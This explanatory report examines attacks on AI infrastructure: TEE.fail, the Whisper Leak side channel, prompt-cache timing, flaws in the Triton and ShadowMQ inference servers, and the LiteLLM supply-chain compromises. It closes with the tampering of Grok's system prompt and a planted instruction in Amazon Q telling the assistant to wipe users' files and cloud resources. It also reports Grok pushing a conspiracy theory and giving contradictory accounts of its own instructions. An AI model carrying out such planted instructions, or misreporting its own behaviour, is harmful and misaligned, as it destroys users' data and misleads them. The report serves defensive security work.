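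### When a data centre can rule out physical attacks

Neither Intel nor AMD treats TEE.fail as a flaw it has to fix. Intel repeated that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures. Intel also indicated to the researchers that updating the processor's internal code cannot change the memory encryption, so the affected servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

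This position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's operator and wants protection from other customers, outside intruders and administrators who work remotely. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres, and says security at Amazon's and Microsoft's is comparable. An intruder would have to carry an interposer past all this, attach it to a running system and retrieve the recording. Many people could notice the intrusion, and a government could attract less attention by forcing the operator to cooperate.

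Customers are much less protected if they distrust the operator itself. A small hosting company has all the access that TEE.fail requires, and so does anyone who joins a network that accepts hardware from strangers. Yet protection from the operator is a main reason to use a trusted execution environment.

Guards at a data centre also help only if the customer's data go there. According to the forum post, Google publishes its start-up software for protected virtual machines, so anyone could run it in a basement. With Intel's protection, the attestation from the basement would look the same as one from Google's data centre, because it contained no signature from Google about the machine's location. Microsoft's and Amazon's attestations did include an operator's signature, although Amazon's Nitro system does not encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's systems do.

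Intel has since specified how any operator can sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but had not released the tools when the post appeared. Another project, Proof of Cloud, has people inspect the hardware and vouch for its location. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun to check locations or accept only listed processors. These measures make it harder to use a key that someone extracted at home, but they require the customer to trust the operator again.

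*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that uses only software, so the attacker does not need the probe. A flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware lets the attacker run code on the built-in security processor. That code then exploits weak access controls to read the secret seed behind the chip's attestation key. An attacker with the seed could presumably forge attestations, including the claim that the firmware is up to date. The paper demonstrates the attack only on this processor generation, but physical security would not protect those servers from a remote intruder with sufficient rights.

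### How packet sizes reveal a topic

Even an intact trusted execution environment does not hide the size and timing of the packets that leave the server. Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token, or a few at a time, as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, scrambles the text but preserves its length apart from a constant C:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

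If each packet carries one word, the packet with "unfortunately" is 12 bytes longer than the one with "I". A café's network operator, an internet provider or a government agency can record these sizes and the pauses between packets.

In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used a language model to reconstruct the text of answers from the token lengths. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft aimed to recognise only the topic of a question, even when the provider sends several tokens together.

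They chose the legality of money laundering as the topic. A language model wrote 100 versions of the question, and the researchers sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models from various providers. They added 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained three kinds of classifier, programs that learn to sort examples into groups, on the recorded sizes and timings. They tested the classifiers on 20 versions of the question that were held out of training.

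The precision of such a classifier is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and its recall is the share of conversations on the topic that it flags. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes performance over all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 100 per cent, and guessing would score about 50 per cent on these data. In the paper's detailed results, the best classifier scored at least 98 per cent for 13 of the 28 models, although the paper's text gives the number as 17. The lowest score was 71.2 per cent.

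McDonald and Bar Or also projected the precision for a more realistic case, in which one conversation is on the topic for every 10,000 that are not. The table shows some of their results.

| Model and provider | AUPRC | Precision at 5% recall | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall | Tokens per packet (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
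| GPT-4o-mini, Microsoft | 93.4% | 100% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-plus, Alibaba | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% | 4.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 55.3 |
| Nova Lite, Amazon | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.2 |

GPT-4o-mini leaked much more through OpenAI's service than through Microsoft's, so the way a provider delivers answers affects the leak. An audit of the model alone would miss this difference. An auditor could measure the leak by recording traffic from an ordinary customer account, as McDonald and Bar Or did.

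### What 100 per cent precision means

Seventeen of the 28 models reached a projected precision of 100 per cent at 20 per cent recall. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), the company's announcement, describes such results as "no false alarms". This is too strong for the amount of data behind them. If r is the recall and f is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, then

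precision = r / (r + 10,000 × f)

The published figures are consistent with a test on about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total. One false alarm among them makes 10,000 × f about 4.3, so precision at 50 per cent recall is 10.5 per cent, the figure in the table for Qwen2.5-plus and three other models. A precision of 100 per cent means that the classifier raised no false alarms in those 2,340 conversations. A single false alarm would have reduced precision at 20 per cent recall to 4.5 per cent.

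Even with no false alarms in 2,340 conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3/2,340, or 0.13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the precision at 20 per cent recall would be only 1.5 per cent, so 98 or 99 of every 100 people flagged would not have asked the question. The true precision may be much higher, but the test was too small to establish that. Microsoft cautions that the projections depend on the volume and diversity of its data.

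Even 1.5 per cent could be useful to a secret police force. A flagged person would be about 150 times as likely as a random user to have asked about the topic, and the police could watch that person's later conversations for more evidence. McDonald and Bar Or found that the classifiers improved with more training data. However, they tested only one topic and only single questions. Random questions from Quora probably include few about tax evasion or fraud. Answers to such questions might resemble those about money laundering and cause more false alarms.

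### Padding, batching and false packets

The researchers informed the providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or did not reply. All the results in the table predate the fixes.

OpenAI's fix adds text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer, so that a packet's size no longer reveals the length of its token. Microsoft adopted the same method, and Mistral adopted a similar one. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding and two other defences on GPT-4o-mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

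| Defence | AUPRC without it | AUPRC with it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of random length in each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | Timing still leaks |
| Five tokens in each packet | 98.2% | 94.8% | The answer appears in larger steps |
| False packets at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

These reductions look small, yet Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service no longer practical. Both can be true because, for a rare topic, a few extra false alarms can make an attack impractical even when its AUPRC is still above 90 per cent, as the GPT-4o-mini results for OpenAI and Microsoft in the earlier table suggest. But a better classifier could make the attack practical again, and padding does little to protect a user whose topic is common among the people being observed. Sending five tokens at a time worked much better on most of the other models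 tested.

Users can protect themselves by switching off streaming where the service allows it. Microsoft also recommends a virtual private network (VPN), which carries all of a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to another company. The café's network then can't see which packets belong to the chatbot, but the VPN company can.

Speculative decoding, a technique for producing answers faster, opens another leak. A quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. Correct guesses come out together, so the pattern of packets reveals how predictable the text was. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an observer identified which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, with accuracy between 77.6 and 100 per cent across four versions of the technique. When the answers were more random, accuracy fell to 24 per cent for one version,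 still well above the 2 per cent expected from guessing. These figures do not measure the risk from mass surveillance, because choosing among 50 prompts is far easier than finding one topic in a city's internet traffic.

### Timing leaks from a shared cache

An attacker who can't see other customers' traffic can still use a provider's shared cache to test guesses about their prompts. Suppose a law firm starts every prompt with a standard sentence that contains the client's name. An attacker who knows the rest of the sentence could send it with different likely names and look for the one that gets a fast answer.

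The guess has to match from the first token, and the victim's entry must still be in the cache. The attacker can't confirm a result by sending the same guess again, because the first attempt is now cached and the repeat would be fast whether or not it was correct. Network delays also make the timing less reliable. The attack therefore suits short secrets inside predictable text and would rarely recover a free-form question.

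In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) detected such a cache at seven providers, including OpenAI. From the timings, they also inferred the undisclosed architecture of OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for searching. The model reused the beginning of an earlier text even when the ending differed, which is possible only if it processes each token without looking at later ones. They concluded that it was a decoder-only transformer, the design that most chatbots use.

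Keeping a separate cache for each customer prevents one customer from learning another's prompts this way. The provider then has to process common prompt openings separately for each customer, so the cache saves less time and money.

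## Breaking in through the software that runs models: Triton and LiteLLM

TEE.fail recovers secrets piece by piece from encrypted blocks, and Whisper Leak does so from packet sizes. An intruder who takes over the inference server can read prompts, answers and weights directly, because the server has to hold them in readable form while the model runs.

Inference servers attract attackers for other reasons too. They accept requests over a network, and they usually have broad rights on the machine because they load model files, control the GPUs and start other programs. A large service runs many of them in a cluster, so an intruder who controls one can try to reach the rest. Their developers also copy code from each other, so a mistake in one product can turn up in several others.

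Attackers have two main ways to break in through the software that runs models. They can exploit a flaw that programmers left by accident, as in Nvidia's Triton server, or slip malicious code into a package that companies trust and install. A hacking group did the latter in March 2026 with LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to language models.

### How an error message exposed Triton

Triton is free software for running models built with any of the major machine-learning frameworks. (It is not the torchtriton package that attackers imitated in 2022.) Triton passes each request to a backend, a component that runs models from a particular framework. The cloud security company Wiz examined the Python backend, which several other backends also rely on. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how three flaws together could let an outsider without an account take over the server.

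The Python backend consists of two programs, one that handles requests and one that runs the model's code. They exchange data through shared memory, an area of main memory that both can read and write. The area has a long, unique name, and the design is safe only if outsiders don't know that name.

Triton also offers shared memory to its users, for speed. A user can place large inputs in a memory area, tell Triton the area's name, and avoid sending the data over the network. The attack turns this feature against the server:

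1. The attacker sends an unusually large request. It causes an error, and the error message contains the full name of the backend's private area.
2. The attacker registers that name as if the area were their own. Triton does not check whether it is.
3. The attacker's next requests, which look ordinary, read from the private area or write to it. The area holds the messages between the two programs and pointers to other data. By altering these, the attacker can corrupt memory elsewhere and may eventually run chosen code on the server, which is called remote code execution.

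The first flaw, an error message that reveals too much, looks harmless on its own because many programs have it. Wiz outlined possible ways to carry out the third step but withheld the details, so outsiders cannot judge how reliably it works. But OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), a public record of one of the flaws, lists remote code execution, data tampering, information disclosure and denial of service as possible results.

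According to Wiz, an intruder could steal the models, read users' data, manipulate the answers and attack other machines in the network. The intruder could change the answers without changing the weights, because code on the server can rewrite the text before users see it. Neither an earlier audit nor a fingerprint of the model file would reveal such tampering.

Wiz reported the flaws to Nvidia on 15 May 2025. Nvidia confirmed receipt the next day and released a corrected version, 25.07, on 4 August, 81 days after the report. Nvidia's advisory covered more than a dozen flaws in Triton, according to SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models*.

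Dataconomy (2025) reported that Wiz's Nir Ohfeld knew of no attack that had used the flaws at the time. Once the flaws were published, however, attackers knew where to look, and any server without the update was still vulnerable. Dataconomy names Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Siemens and American Express among Triton's users, although a company can use Triton without letting outsiders connect to it.

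### ShadowMQ: one mistake in six servers

Oligo, another security company, found the same mistake in six inference servers. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) traces it to how the servers combine two common tools. ZeroMQ carries messages between programs, and Python's pickle module converts a program's data to bytes and back. Those bytes can include instructions, which pickle carries out as it loads them. Some tampered model files rely on the same behavior.

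Pickle is acceptable between two programs that only their operator can reach. But these servers accepted messages over the network without checking who sent them, so anyone who could connect could send a message that ran code of their choice.

Oligo first noticed this in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its Llama models. Oligo's researchers then found nearly identical code in other servers, because programmers had copied whole files from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's Max Server used code from both vLLM and SGLang.

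| Server | Fix | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | A message format that carries only data | October 2024 |
| vLLM (open-source project) | A new engine without the flaw as the default | May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | A check that each message carries a code made with a secret key | May 2025 |
| Max Server (Modular) | A message format that carries only data | June 2025 |
| SGLang (open-source project) | Incomplete | Still open in November 2025 |
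| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft research software) | None | Still open in November 2025 |

SGLang is the more worrying of the two unpatched servers. Its project page lists xAI, Nvidia, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure among its users, while Sarathi-Serve is a research tool.

Copying also makes a flaw harder to track. Security teams often check the names and versions of their software against a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a CVE number. An entry for vLLM does not alert a company that runs the same code under another name. Lumelsky calls known flaws that lack a catalogue entry "shadow vulnerabilities".

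The number of servers an attacker could have reached is uncertain. Oligo found thousands of unencrypted ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers in commercial use. But ZeroMQ has many uses outside AI, and an open connection does not prove that the program behind it uses pickle, so the number of vulnerable inference servers was probably much smaller. Assessors also disagreed about how dangerous Meta's flaw was. The Hacker News (2025) lists two severity scores for it, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

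Oligo recorded working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server, but Lumelsky reports no real victims. Besides patching, the report recommends authenticating every message and blocking outside networks from these connections. Blocking outside networks would have protected even the servers that had no fix, at least from attackers on the internet.

### How attackers gained the right to publish LiteLLM

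LiteLLM gives programmers a single interface to more than 100 language models. A company can also run it as a gateway for all its requests, and the gateway then stores the company's access keys for each model provider. Programmers usually install LiteLLM from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public index of Python software. It is usually installed 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

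The attack began with a different program, Trivy, which scans software for known security flaws. On 19 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP released a tampered version of it. Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels of the component that runs Trivy in automated builds. A build configured to use an older version by its label could therefore receive the tampered code too.

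LiteLLM ran Trivy whenever it built a new release. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), describe three weaknesses in that process.

- The build system did not fix the version of Trivy, so it downloaded the tampered one.
- All the steps of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could read data meant for other steps.
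- That environment contained permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI and elsewhere.

Dholakia and Jaff's current understanding is that the tampered scanner gave the attackers the credentials, which they used to upload two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. The public source code remained clean, so inspecting it would have revealed nothing wrong. Checking the package's name would not have helped users either because, as Datadog Security Labs point out, this was the real LiteLLM package. In the torchtriton case, the attackers had uploaded a separate package under a confusing name.

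### What the tampered versions collected

The attackers published version 1.82.7 on 24 March at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the harmful code in the first version ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. The second version added a start-up file that ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, including programs that did not use LiteLLM.

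According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys administrators use to log in to other machines, and secrets in the settings of running programs. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* adds that the malware tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster and could install a backdoor that regularly checked for more code to run.

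The descriptions of the malware mention no altered prompts or answers. But prompts and answers pass through the gateway, and the backdoor could later have loaded code to read or change them. An audit of the models behind the gateway would have missed this, since those models often run at another company, which the attackers never entered.

### Discovery, exposure and victims

The attack was exposed because the second version's start-up file accidentally caused processes to multiply until the machine crashed. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware that spreads through Kubernetes* (2026) reports that Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch discovered the malware after a crash in Cursor, a code editor. McMahon then noticed that LiteLLM's source repository had no releases matching the two versions.

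Integrity360 (2026), a security company, puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the public discussion with spam and used hijacked maintainer accounts to close it. A version without the bug might have stayed on PyPI for much longer.

LiteLLM says the tampered versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from the first upload until it blocked the package. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the index and counted over 119,000 downloads of the two versions. At LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 downloads, even if every installation had fetched a tampered version.

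At the same rate, there would have been about 258,000 installations over 2 hours and 32 minutes. The tampered versions therefore made up about 46 per cent of the total, in line with PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of installations automatically fetch the newest version. There were fewer victims than downloads, because one company's automated builds may download a package many times a day.

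In August 2026, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a leaked 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) names Samsung, Cisco, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, among the companies. AWS sells access to many language models, but finding a company's domain in the archive does not show that the attackers got into its systems or its models.

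TeamPCP also attacked other packages, including telnyx, which is used for telephone services. On 27 March it published tampered versions of telnyx, which stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI traces this attack, like the one on LiteLLM, to a credential exposed through Trivy. It warns that such attacks can lead to others, because attackers can use publishing credentials stolen from programmers' machines to tamper with another package, then steal more credentials from its users.

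In May, the group published a version of Mistral AI's official Python package that Mistral had never released. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using the package, as its *Security Update* explains. After the March attack, Nvidia's Jim Fan had recommended a similar approach, replacing long chains of dependencies with lean, custom software. This removes one risk but gives companies more of their own code to check, and the ShadowMQ case suggests that hurried programmers may copy mistakes into it.

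### The second LiteLLM compromise, in October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, and IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes the new safeguards. The build system signed its images (packaged, ready-to-run copies of the software) and published through PyPI's Trusted Publishers scheme, which uses short-lived credentials. Only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. On 21 October 2026, this system nevertheless built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

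The cause was an old mistake. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a master key that ended up in a public repository in May. LiteLLM noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key, as Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) and IT-Administrator supply the next steps:

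1. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter an internal tool for running AI agents. There the attacker found an access token that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its source code.
2. With the owner's rights, the attacker ran automated jobs that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
3. At the start of the week of the release, LiteLLM relaxed the laptop rule so that engineers could deliver daily bug fixes. Any two of them could now start and approve a release, and on 21 October the attacker used stolen tokens to do both.
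4. The attacker changed the release process so that it took its source code from "Berri-AI/litellm". The genuine repository is "BerriAI/litellm", without the hyphen.

The jobs in the second step left traces, which Zanki (2026) found after the release and reported in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*. If LiteLLM's maintainers had noticed the traces earlier, they would have had 11 days to revoke the tokens.

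A customer who checked the signature on the October release would have found it valid, because LiteLLM's own system had made it. Comparing the release with the official source code, which did not contain the malware, could have exposed the tampering. So could checking the image's build record, which named the false repository. The reproducible builds that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend would have shown that the release did not match the source code. In November, LiteLLM switched to signatures that need no stored key, according to LiteLLM (2026). This protects against theft of the signing key, but not against an attacker who controls the release process and uses it to sign something harmful.

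The malicious version was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. It also reached the official images, which were not affected in March, and the compromised images stayed up for over two and a half hours. Wiz put the number of PyPI downloads at about 49,000. The security firm Socket gives 23 million downloads for a normal week, so this would be about a fifth of all downloads in the period, compared with nearly half in March. The share may have fallen because more users had stopped fetching the newest version automatically, but the figures come from different counts and may not be comparable.

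According to Help Net Security, this version looked for login files for AI tools such as Claude, Codex and Gemini, and the provider keys in the gateway's database, as well as the usual credentials. Socket's researchers caution that these targets don't show what the attackers obtained. A second component kept checking a file on GitHub for the address of more code to run, but the file was empty when Socket looked at it on the day of the attack.

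The attackers obtained some cloud credentials. About four and a half hours after the theft, Wiz saw them testing Amazon accounts and checking which language models each account could use. Wiz links this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run models at someone else's expense.

### Patching, isolation and pinned versions

Patching corrects flaws in legitimate code, but in both LiteLLM attacks the update itself contained the malware. Developers can guard against malicious updates by pinning dependencies, or specifying the exact version of each package to install. Pinning is most secure when it includes a digital fingerprint of each file, because attackers can move a version label to different code, as they did with Trivy. In March, LiteLLM's official image was safe because its builders had pinned its packages.

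| Case | Known attacks on real victims | Prompt patching | Isolation | Pinned versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | None known in August 2025 | Closes the flaw from 4 August 2025 | Helps if outsiders cannot reach the server directly | No help, and an old pin keeps the flaw |
| ShadowMQ | None reported | Closes the flaw where a full fix exists | Blocks strangers who cannot reach the connection | No help, and an old pin keeps the flaw |
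| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes, with a large archive of stolen data | No help, and an automatic update installed the malware | Separate build steps would have kept the scanner away from the publishing credentials | Protected users with an earlier version |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Yes, with stolen cloud credentials in use within hours | No help, and an automatic update installed the malware | Narrower rights for the agent tool's token would have limited the break-in | Protected users with an earlier version |

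Isolation can also limit the damage on the victim's side. A gateway that can connect only to approved addresses could not have sent the stolen keys to the attackers' server, unless the malware found another way to send them. A trusted execution environment would have done little to protect a company that had built the tampered package into its own software, because the attestation would have matched the tampered build.

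PyPI recommends a dependency cooldown, in which the installer ignores any version younger than a set age, such as three days. That delay would have kept out all the tampered releases of LiteLLM and telnyx, which disappeared from PyPI within four hours. A cooldown works only if somebody finds the malware during the wait. In March, the malware was found because someone had installed the new version immediately, although security companies also scan new packages without waiting for victims.

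A cooldown also delays urgent fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, which update packages automatically, skip the wait for security fixes by default.

LiteLLM shows why a pinned version needs regular review. After the March attack, the company told users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a new release. Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, later disclosed an accidental flaw in how the gateway checks access keys, which allowed SQL injection, where an attacker's input reaches the database as a command. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.82.6 and the first malware-free release after the attack. Users who had pinned 1.82.6 avoided the malware but were exposed to the flaw until they moved to version 1.83.7 or later. Version 1.81.15 had neither problem, but users choosing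 a version in March could not have known that.

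## Changing the instructions around a model: Grok and Amazon Q

The tampered versions of LiteLLM carried hostile code, but an attacker can also change what an AI product does by editing plain text. A company stores the system prompt in a file or database, and an edit takes effect for every user from the next request on. The edit requires no training run and no knowledge of machine learning.

In symbols, the probability that a model gives the answer y to a request x is

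P(y | s, x; θ)

Here s is the system prompt and θ is the model's weights. Replacing s can change the model's answers without changing θ. An audit result therefore applies only to the system prompt the auditor used.

The AI company xAI said its staff twice made unapproved changes to the instructions of its chatbot Grok in 2025. In July of that year, an outsider slipped file-deletion instructions into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Q.

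### February 2025: the sources Grok had to ignore

Grok is xAI's chatbot, and it answers questions on the social network X. Elon Musk owns both companies. In February 2025, a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the instructions given to the Grok 3 model. VentureBeat reported that the instructions included a line telling Grok to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation.

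Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. In posts that Fortune (2025) quotes, he said an employee had made it without asking anyone for confirmation because they thought it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI reversed the change after users reported it, according to The Decoder (2025). Press reports describe the episode as brief but do not state when it began.

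If Babuschkin's account is right, one employee acting alone could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions. Users found the change because xAI did not hide the prompt at the time.

### May 2025: an unwanted topic in every conversation

On 14 May, Grok began to bring up the far-right conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. When users complained, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says this went on for several hours.

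xAI explained the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account on X at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did require a review of prompt changes this time, but the review "was circumvented in this incident", in the company's words as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI did not say what happened to whoever was responsible.

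The company restored the earlier prompt and announced three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, according to its statement in IT-Online. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. A team would also watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

Outsiders could confirm only part of this account.

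| Claim | Evidence from outside xAI |
|---|---|
| In February, the prompt told Grok to ignore certain sources | Users found the text, and xAI confirmed it |
| One employee made the February change alone | None, only Babuschkin's statement |
| In May, Grok raised "white genocide" in unrelated replies | Public replies, seen by many users and confirmed by CNBC and Gizmodo |
| A changed prompt caused the May replies | Indirect: the behaviour started and stopped suddenly |
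| Someone got round the review in May | None, only xAI's statement |

Grok's own explanations do not help establish the cause, because a language model can generate a false explanation as easily as any other text. Its answer to CNBC was that nobody had programmed it to promote the theory, but other users got the answer that it had instructions to treat the theory as real.

The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that Musk had repeatedly promoted the same narrative and questions whether a lone employee made the change. This is a reason for an outside check of xAI's account, but it is not evidence of who made the edit.

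The full effect of the change is also unclear. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" may have affected this answer, but the only source for that instruction is Grok itself. By 19 May, xAI had not said whether the change and the Holocaust answer were connected. If so, an edit about one country altered answers on another subject, which would make the effects of even a short instruction hard to predict.

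### How an outsider's text got into Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an assistant that programmers install as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. It can run commands on the programmer's computer and manage cloud accounts. Amazon develops the extension in a public repository, where anyone can propose a change.

Amazon's build service, CodeBuild, can test such proposals automatically, which means running a stranger's code. According to Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2025), that code could search the build machine's memory for the token that CodeBuild used to access the repository. The token for Q allowed writing as well as reading, so the attacker could add text directly to the official source code. Amazon's release process then automatically included that text in the published version.

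In *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity worked out the dates from public records.

| Time (UTC), July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:10 | The attacker puts the harmful text in a file in the repository |
| 13 July, 20:30 | The attacker changes the packaging script so that it fetches this file |
| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 with the text inside |
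| 18 July, 23:21 | Amazon removes the attacker's change to the script |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media reports the attack |

The changed script fetched the text only when Amazon built a version for the public, so tests ran without it. The attacker also copied the description of someone else's harmless change.

The extension was supposed to pass the text to the assistant as a task, not as a system prompt, and without asking the user to approve each step. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* and SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) report that the text told the assistant to return the computer to a nearly new state, delete the user's files and cloud resources, and continue until it had finished. The attacker did not need to tamper with the assistant's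 model, because the model would have been carrying out an instruction from its own application.

The hacker told 404 Media that he or she wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and that Amazon had handed over administrator credentials after a simple proposal. Bargury searched the public records for the proposal and found nothing. As The Stack explains, an attacker can erase such a proposal once the automatic build has run, so the missing record does not disprove the hacker's account. AWS's explanation is more detailed, and Wiz later used much the same method to obtain a token from another Amazon repository.

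### Why nothing was deleted

The extension had been installed more than 964,000 times since its launch, but Amazon's bulletin does not say how many users received version 1.84.0, which was the newest version for about 31 hours.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says that the malicious code did not execute and attributes the lack of damage to a syntax error (a mistake in the code's grammar). Wiz says the code did run on users' machines but failed because of a typo. The description in the public catalogue of flaws, as given in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, reconciles the two accounts by saying that the injected code ran when the extension started, but the error stopped it from calling the assistant. The hacker claims the mistake was deliberate.

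Amazon said it had confirmed that no customer resources were affected. Corey Quinn objected in the newsletter Last Week in AWS that Amazon could not know this, because the assistant was instructed to record its deletions in a file on the user's computer. Quinn wrote this before Amazon mentioned the syntax error. If every copy contained the same error, the call failed on every machine, and Amazon could establish that by reading the code. The error does not rule out other tampering done with the same token. Bargury told The Stack that Amazon should disclose what else the token could reach and how long its repositories had been exposed.

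Amazon replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and told customers to update to 1.85.0. It learned of the problem from security researchers, and it thanks researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Amazon published its security bulletin on the evening of 23 July, California time, hours after the press report and more than four days after releasing the corrected version. Quinn criticised Amazon for not disclosing the incident itself, as did McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information.

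The first repair was also incomplete. After the Q incident, Amazon had begun to protect the memory of its build machines, but had overlooked one process that held a token. In August 2025, Wiz took over the repository of another Amazon programming kit, which Wiz found in 66 per cent of cloud environments. Wiz's *CodeBreach*, published in January 2026, explains that a filter meant to admit only trusted maintainers also admitted some strangers. Amazon corrected the filter within two days of Wiz's report. AWS (2026) says it then audited its other open-source repositories and found that no other attacker had exploited the flaw. Amazon has since announced the end of support for Q Developer (Sharma, *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*).

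### An insider with access and an outsider without it

According to xAI, the people who changed Grok's prompt already had access to it. They did not have to steal a password or exploit a software flaw, so the usual signs of a break-in were absent. The Amazon attacker started with no permissions and obtained them from a badly protected build service. A read-only repository token would have stopped this attacker, but it would not have helped at xAI, where employees needed to edit the prompt for their work.

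Both changes had to pass through a company's own process before they reached users. The attacker's text was in Amazon's repository for four days before the release, and nobody removed it. Amazon's later correction had three reviewers, which Bargury found was more than usual for that project.

An insider can edit a prompt far more easily than train a hidden loyalty into the weights. The edit is also easier to undo, because anyone who reads the added text can understand it, and removing the text ends its effect.

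The models would have passed an audit of their weights in all three incidents. If xAI's account is correct, Grok's weights were the same on the morning of 14 May as they were the night before. At Amazon, the attacker did not alter the model.

### Would monitoring have found a subtler change?

People discovered Grok's change in May within hours by reading its replies, even if nobody had checked the prompt, but the behaviour was about as conspicuous as it could be. The same strange topic came up in replies to people who had asked about baseball, and the replies were public, so a reporter could collect examples. In a private chatbot, each user would have seen one odd answer and might have taken it for an ordinary mistake.

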